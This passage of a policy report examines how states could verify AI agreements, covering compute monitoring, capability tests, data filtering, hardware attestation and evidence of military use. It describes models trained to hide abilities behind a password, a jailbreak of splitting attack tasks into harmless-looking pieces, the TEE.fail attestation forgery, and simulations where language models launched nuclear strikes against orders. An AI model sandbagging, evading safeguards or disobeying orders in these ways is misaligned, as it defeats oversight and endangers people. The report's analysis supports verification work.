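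Engineers have begun testing these ideas on larger equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the British firm's pilot, which combines network taps with reruns on a rack of Nvidia H200s. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. This is the right kind of test, because a method that works on a cooperative operator may fail against a hostile one. But one rack holds far fewer chips than a data centre with 10,000, and few people work in the field. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) records that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting on these methods in May.

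### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley doubts that better technology will be enough. He considers an agreement stricter than the sample declaration. Under this agreement, the United States and China would announce large training runs in advance and carry out no unannounced ones. Each would gain early warning of the other's progress. This assumes that neither expects a small lead to become permanent, since a country that did would rather hide its progress from its rival.

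Even with such a bargain, he argues, familiar problems would make one another worse. A state restricts what inspectors see because it fears what they might infer. The restrictions leave doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand closer checks, which revive the fear of spying. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman described becomes a cycle. AI can speed it up, because software that finds hidden training runs can also extract secrets from innocent records, including old ones that a rival has kept.

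The site and power capacity in the sample declaration should not be very sensitive, since satellites can already find a data centre that large. An exact count of chips is more sensitive, because a rival could add up the counts across the country and work out how much computing power the government could redirect to its armed forces in a crisis.

Daley's argument applies best to the training run. If the government at first agreed to give only a yearly total for electricity use, critics abroad could object that the total might conceal a second run, and demand continuous power readings. Those readings might show when the company started each experiment, how often its equipment failed and when its next model was nearly ready. The company would complain, the government would offer less detail, and the critics could again object that a second run might be concealed.

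Opponents of an agreement can exploit such doubts even when the technical problem is real. During the argument over a nuclear test ban, scientists established that a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity, but the science alone could not settle how much risk to accept. Daley recounts that opponents of the ban emphasised the assumptions that made this look easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the other evidence.

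One reply is to design checks that reveal less, such as hash commitments and secure reruns, which let inspectors test a few records without collecting the rest. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls filterability. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited tasks, but notes that nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system can do this when facing a hostile state. Even a system that did could not limit what a rival learned from its own satellites and spies.

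States could also ask for less certainty. Panda argues that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. The sampling figures support this, because a few checks can expose a very large violation, while finding ten stray chips takes thousands of checks. If the two states agreed beforehand that only runs above 10²⁵ operations mattered, inspectors would have less reason to examine the small experiments that companies most want to hide. Critics could still demand a lower threshold, especially if cheaper training made smaller runs dangerous.

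Daley proposes joint testing before governments fix their positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing methods that states later used to verify the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI is moving too fast for such a long process, so he suggests short rounds of tests to measure what each method detects, what confidential information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. Panda also proposes an exchange among verification experts. Joint tests would at least give governments measurements instead of guesses, though a government that did not want an agreement could still dispute them.

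Daley's examples show parts of the cycle in different negotiations, but not all of it, and no state has yet monitored a rival's AI chips. It therefore seems best to treat his argument as a warning about design. The danger is greatest with continuous monitoring of individual training runs and much smaller with a yearly list of large sites. But a yearly list gives other states hardly any warning. If the state filed it each April, others would learn of the sample run about a year after it finished, when the developer could have made any number of copies of the model.

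### How much computing, and where

If every check on the sample declaration succeeded, a rival would know who owned the 10,000 chips at a certain address and that they had performed about 3 × 10²⁵ operations between January and April. It would not know whether the result was a customer service chatbot, a model that plans air strikes, or a general model that could do either job. Power meters can sometimes distinguish training from answering requests, but the chips do the same kind of arithmetic on a medical textbook as on a targeting manual.

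The amount of computing is also an unreliable guide to what a model can do. Daley points out that developers can get more out of the same computing as their methods improve, and that a model can gain new abilities by spending longer on each answer, without a new training run to declare. Baker and colleagues add that small models may often be enough for narrow military uses, so some of the systems a neighbour fears most might never reach the threshold. To learn what the sample run was for, inspectors would have to examine the training data, the finished model and the people using it.

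## How could a claim about what a model can do, or is used for, be checked?

A state could add three claims to its declaration about the sample data centre: that the model trained there lacks a dangerous capability, that this is the model now in service, and that nobody uses it for a named hostile purpose. Each claim is harder to check than the one before. Examiners can test the first by running the model file. For the second, they would need to establish which file is on thousands of servers. For the third, they would need to know what people do with the model, often on networks that no outsider may see.

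### What a capability test can show

Examiners test for a capability by giving a model tasks and counting how many it completes. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in this way. CAISI (2026) describes two hacking tests.

One test used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs in web pages, and the model had to turn each into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the strongest models achieved in 20 of the 41 cases on average. In the other test, the model had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, compared with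 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten.

That one success proves that the model can do the job, at least on a network with no defenders, but the failures prove much less. If the 41 browser tasks were all equally hard, a model that failed every one could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%. A low success rate isn't very reassuring either, because an attacker with a one-in-ten chance per attempt has an 88% chance of getting in at least once in 20 tries.

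Another state may also get more out of a model than the examiners did, by writing better instructions, adding tools, allowing more time or training it further. In July, Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on Moonshot's own hacking test. By October, Moonshot had given the same model much more training, and it scored 81%. A government that had taken the July result as proof that China's best open model could not write serious attacks would by then have been wrong.

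A model can also be trained to hide an ability. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform badly unless the request contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability. Training on a few good demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover it. Examiners can therefore defeat at least the simpler versions of this trick if they are allowed to train the model, but they are much less able to do so if they can only send it questions.

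Even a genuine low score does not show why a model did poorly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 largely on answers from Anthropic's Claude, as the American science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have contained little about hacking. If so, the model's weakness was an unintended result of its training data and not a sign of restraint.

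Government institutes can do these tests better than most outsiders because their staff know how to test a model's limits, and American companies let the two institutes test with safeguards switched off. But July's test was a joint effort by two allies on a third country's model. China could not easily test Anthropic's Mythos model in return, since Washington ordered the company in June to bar foreign nationals from it (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

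Rivals who tested a model together would have to protect the questions as well as the model. A developer who saw the questions in advance could train the model to fail, and anyone who reads a good set of questions about weapons learns what its writers know. The rivals would also have to agree on what score is low enough. Baker and colleagues point out that confirming a score below some limit does not show whether the limit addresses the danger that caused concern.

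### Removing the knowledge

A developer might do better to keep hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, than to take the usual approach of training a finished model to refuse. Anyone who has the weights can typically undo refusal training with a few hundred more training steps.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough public experiment on this, reported in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (fragments of words). A program flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A less strict version passed the flagged documents from the final stage to a second program, which restored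 almost half of them. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The filtered models scored much lower on multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology and were no worse at other tasks. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million tokens of relevant biology over 10,000 steps. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as models whose developers had applied protections after training.

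This is an impressive result, but 300 million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the original training. A state with a weapons programme could train the model on far more, including its own unpublished research. The filtered models could also use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attack that combined further training with looked-up documents. A state that relies on filtered data can therefore claim that its model would not help an amateur much, but that claim does not cover what its own scientists could do with the same model.

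In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The method worked better on larger models. In the largest, it reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have. This is encouraging because many protections weaken as models grow.

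Both experiments dealt with subjects that have their own vocabulary, which helps a filter find them. Hacking is harder to separate out because much of it is ordinary programming used for a hostile purpose, and no company would remove programming from a model that it sells to programmers.

### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October 2026, Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the training that follows the main stage.

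During that training, the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in a later stage, where the model practises tasks and earns rewards. Moonshot removed both, kept the general coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with a version trained on everything.

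The comparison used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the software run code that the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores for the two older or rival models in the table.

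| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with the security material left in | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since July. Most of the rest seems to have come from training on ordinary tasks, as one would expect if hacking is largely good programming. Moonshot also appears not to have changed Kimi K3's original training, so the model may have kept whatever it had already learned about security. O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch, which may explain part of the difference in results.

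When Maier wrote, nobody outside the company could check any of this. After Moonshot published the weights, Britain's AISI ran its own tests and published the results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, a difference that could easily be chance. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 narrowly failed. Martin adds that each successful attack cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers did not have to modify or trick it.

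### What a rival government should infer

The tests show that the released model has the capability, and Moonshot did not claim otherwise. It said that it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). That statement holds up fairly well, since Mythos 5 dates from June, Anthropic has stronger models, and two newer OpenAI models had completed a network attack that both Kimi and Mythos 5 failed to complete. AISI's July estimate that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months still seems about right.

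The removal is weak evidence of intent. Under the test from the earlier Bayes example, a hostile state must be less willing than a peaceful state to send the signal, but a hostile state could easily have sent this one. It could publish the model that scores 81% and keep the one that scores 90.5%. Moonshot trained the stronger version to make the comparison, and has no obligation to delete that version or keep it from the Chinese government.

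Moonshot may also have had other reasons for what it did. In the week before the release, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for discovering vulnerabilities. Moonshot was about to publish its model's weights, so it had an obvious reason to limit the model's hacking abilities. It was also under pressure from the United States, which had accused it in July of using banned Nvidia chips. A rival might read the draft controls as a plan to keep the best hacking tools in China, although the United States restricts Mythos for much the same reason.

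Moonshot did, however, measure the effect of its own safeguard and publish a number showing that the effect was small. A company that only wanted good publicity could have announced the removal and left the number out. The disclosure is therefore some evidence of how Moonshot behaves, but it reveals very little about the Chinese armed forces. Maier suggests that others could ask every developer for the same comparison.

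Publishing the weights was more informative than removing the data. Any government with enough chips can now test the model on its own secret questions. It can train the model on security material and measure how quickly the lost 9.5 points come back. It can also look for a hidden password by trying to get better performance out of the model. None of this requires inspectors or permission, and Moonshot never learns what the government asked.

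Examiners cannot extract a list of the documents that Moonshot removed from the published weights, or learn anything from them about the version it kept. Published weights establish only the minimum that China can do with AI, while a worried neighbour wants to know the maximum. Publishing them also gives everyone else the same capability, which is a serious drawback when the gain in transparency is small. A state that wanted to reassure others would do better to let a few examiners test a model and keep its weights private.

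### From a fingerprint to a signed result

The second claim is that the servers now run only the model that examiners tested and found acceptable.

A customer can partly check, without the provider's help, whether a service is running the published model it claims to run. The customer puts the same questions many times to the service and to a copy known to be genuine, then compares the patterns of answers. In 2024 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models this way. The answers from 11 of them did not match those produced by the weights Meta had released, probably in most cases because the firm had compressed the model to save money. The method requires a reference copy and permission to ask questions, and a defence ministry is unlikely to grant a rival either.

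Attestation by the hardware could in principle do the job without revealing the model. A confidential audit that combined the capability test with a check on deployment might go like this:

1. The developer computes a hash of the weights, the short fingerprint described in the last section, and gives it to the examiners. The examiners do the same with their test program and questions.
2. A server starts in a protected mode, in which its owner cannot read or change what is in memory. The chip measures each piece of software as it loads and signs the measurements with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
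3. Both sides check the signed measurements. If the software is what they agreed on, the developer sends the encrypted weights and a key to unlock them, and the examiners send their encrypted questions and a key of their own.
4. Inside the protected memory, the program confirms both hashes, runs the test and calculates the score.
5. The server signs a short statement that contains the two hashes, the score and a fresh random number from the examiners, which prevents anyone from presenting an old result as new.
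6. Later, each server in service signs a statement with the hash of the weights that it has loaded. The examiners compare this hash with the one from the test.

The examiners can test the model without seeing its weights or showing the developer their questions. In 2025, Christoph Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a working prototype of the audit stage, called *Attestable Audits*, and used it to run standard tests on a version of Llama 3.1. Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found in 2024 that the protected mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical requests to a language model by less than 7%, and slowed large models by almost nothing.

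Security is the larger problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost under $1,000, they placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the keys that sign attestations on up-to-date Intel machines. They could then forge evidence that an Nvidia chip was running in protected mode. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these features to withstand someone with physical access to the machine. That limit may be acceptable to a bank that rents servers, but in an agreement between states, the state under suspicion would have physical access.

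A lock on the building, tamper-proof cases and seals could help, but they would not remove the need to trust the chip's manufacturer. Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of scanning a finished chip to confirm that its circuits match the published design. Reruns on secure chips would depend less on the manufacturer, but two chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers. Examiners must either force the calculation into a fixed order or tolerate small differences, within which a cheat may be able to hide something.

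A mathematical proof could replace trust in the chip. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang presented a zero-knowledge proof that lets an operator show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing the weights. One proof took up to 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and a busy service answers many requests each second, so an operator might be able to prove a few answers as spot checks but not all of them.

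Even a perfect signature would cover only what was hashed. Operators often compress a model before deploying it, which changes the hash, so examiners would have to test the compressed version too. Operators can also load a small add-on file beside the main weights, which changes the model's behaviour without changing the main file's hash. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos showed that instructions, tools and filters matter as much. The signed statement would need to list everything the server had loaded, and it could not cover servers missing from the declaration.

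### Evidence about use

The third claim, that nobody uses the model for a named purpose, is about what people do. No score or signature can settle it, because people can use a permitted model for a forbidden purpose. Checking it depends on older, less tidy kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could show | How a state could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | Who asked for what, and when | Run its own copy of the model |
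| Procurement records | What a ministry bought, and what it wanted the software to do | Classify the contract, or download a free model |
| Inspectors on site | Which networks, staff and weapons a system is connected to | Change the connections before a visit, or close the room |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Orders and purposes | Tell few people and punish those who talk |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything, at undeclared sites too | Ordinary secrecy |

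Logs are the most detailed record of how a model is used. When a company runs the model on its own servers, it can see every request, which is how Anthropic detected the break-ins of 2025. But those attackers told the model that they worked for a security firm and split the job into harmless-looking pieces, and anyone reading a log has to guess the purpose of a request from its words. Few companies would show their customers' requests to a foreign government. A program in protected memory could count the requests in a forbidden category and report only the total, but it would misclassify some requests, and the operator could still send the sensitive ones elsewhere.

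Outsiders can sometimes read a state's procurement records without asking the state for them. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET study, examined some 66,000 procurement records from the Chinese armed forces and state defence companies and found 343 contracts related to AI. The contracts showed what Chinese officers wanted, such as autonomous vehicles and software for analysing intelligence, but not which projects worked. The most secret purchases were presumably missing.

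A state can use an open model without leaving a purchase record. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built an intelligence tool on Meta's Llama, although Meta's licence forbade military use. Reuters learned of the tool from a paper the researchers had published. Meta had no logs to examine, so it might never have known about the tool if the researchers had not disclosed it. The same would apply to any army that downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro.

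Insiders can reveal uses of a technology that its supplier's own review missed. In May 2025, Microsoft said that an internal review had found no evidence that the Israeli defence ministry had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. In August, *The Guardian* and two partner outlets reported, partly from inside sources, that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated again and announced in September that its business records supported parts of the report. It withdrew some cloud and AI services from the unit.

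This case shows how the kinds of evidence can work together. Microsoft had the records in May but found the problem only after someone told it where to look. Even then, it did not read the customer's data, but relied on information such as how much storage the ministry was using and where. It could also act on what it found because it owned the servers.

Baker and colleagues suggest that states could set up whistleblower programmes limited to violations of an agreement, with private channels so that workers can report without publishing secrets. But a worker who lives in a dictatorship, or who thinks the forbidden use is a patriotic duty, may never come forward. Inspectors can interview staff directly, but a government can coach staff on what to say, and Baker and colleagues warn that better lie detection could be abused.

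### Why classified military use is the weakest point

All these sources of evidence become weaker on a classified military network. The supplier keeps no logs, because the armed forces run their own copy of the model. The contract is secret, security-cleared staff face prison if they talk, and foreign inspectors are not allowed in.

The armed forces keep logs and could in theory disclose some of them, but proof of innocence is as sensitive as proof of guilt would be. An army would have to reveal where its lorries go to show that a model only schedules them, and which targets a model picks to show that it never picks a city. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is probably at its worst here, since even an inspection limited to the forbidden use would expose war plans.

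Armed forces are also likely to train general models further on their own secret data. This produces new weights, with a new hash, that no outside examiner has tested. Civilian test results therefore provide little evidence about the military version, even if the armed forces started from the same published model.

National intelligence is then the main source of evidence left. A government may act on what its spies report, but if it has to keep the evidence secret, it cannot easily convince third countries, and the accused state can deny the accusation. An innocent state cannot rely on intelligence to clear itself either, because it has no control over what its rival's spies find.

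### Promises about one use

A state could respond by making a narrower promise, most obviously to keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons under human control, as the United States and China promised each other in 2024.

Such a promise is attractive because it concerns a small number of systems and people and requires the state to give up almost no civilian benefits. Both sides also lose if a machine makes a mistake. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which researchers had language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in the first study escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. In a later study of 12 models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a simulation is very different from a real military command, but a general who had read the results would have reason to keep a person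 in charge even without such a promise.

A state may have reason to break the promise in secret, even though an automatic system for retaliation can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. In 1985 the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which could pass on the order to fire if a first strike killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step. Moscow kept the system secret, and little about it became public in the West until the 1990s. It seems to have been built to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait before launching, and it could do this without foreigners knowing about it.

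Perimeter suggests that a rival might not notice if a state broke its promise. The systems that control nuclear weapons are among a state's most secret, so having few sites does not make access easier. The American plan to link nuclear command with the network that serves the other forces will also make it harder to tell the two apart.

The wording of a promise can make some difference. The American nuclear policy review of 2022 went further than the 2024 statement and promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing the president's decision, as well as carrying it out. This would cover software that interprets radar, if a future government stood by it. A state could be more specific still and promise never to treat an attack as real based on one AI system's output without confirmation from a second kind of sensor, read by a person.

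Other states could check parts of such a promise without entering a working command post. A government could publish the rule as law, describe the chain of decisions in general terms, and demonstrate the manual steps on retired equipment. Visitors to old American missile sites can already see the two keys that officers had to turn at the same time. A demonstration would show a foreign delegation that the launch equipment was built to require manual operation, but not what information a computer might one day give the officers or how long they would have to question it.
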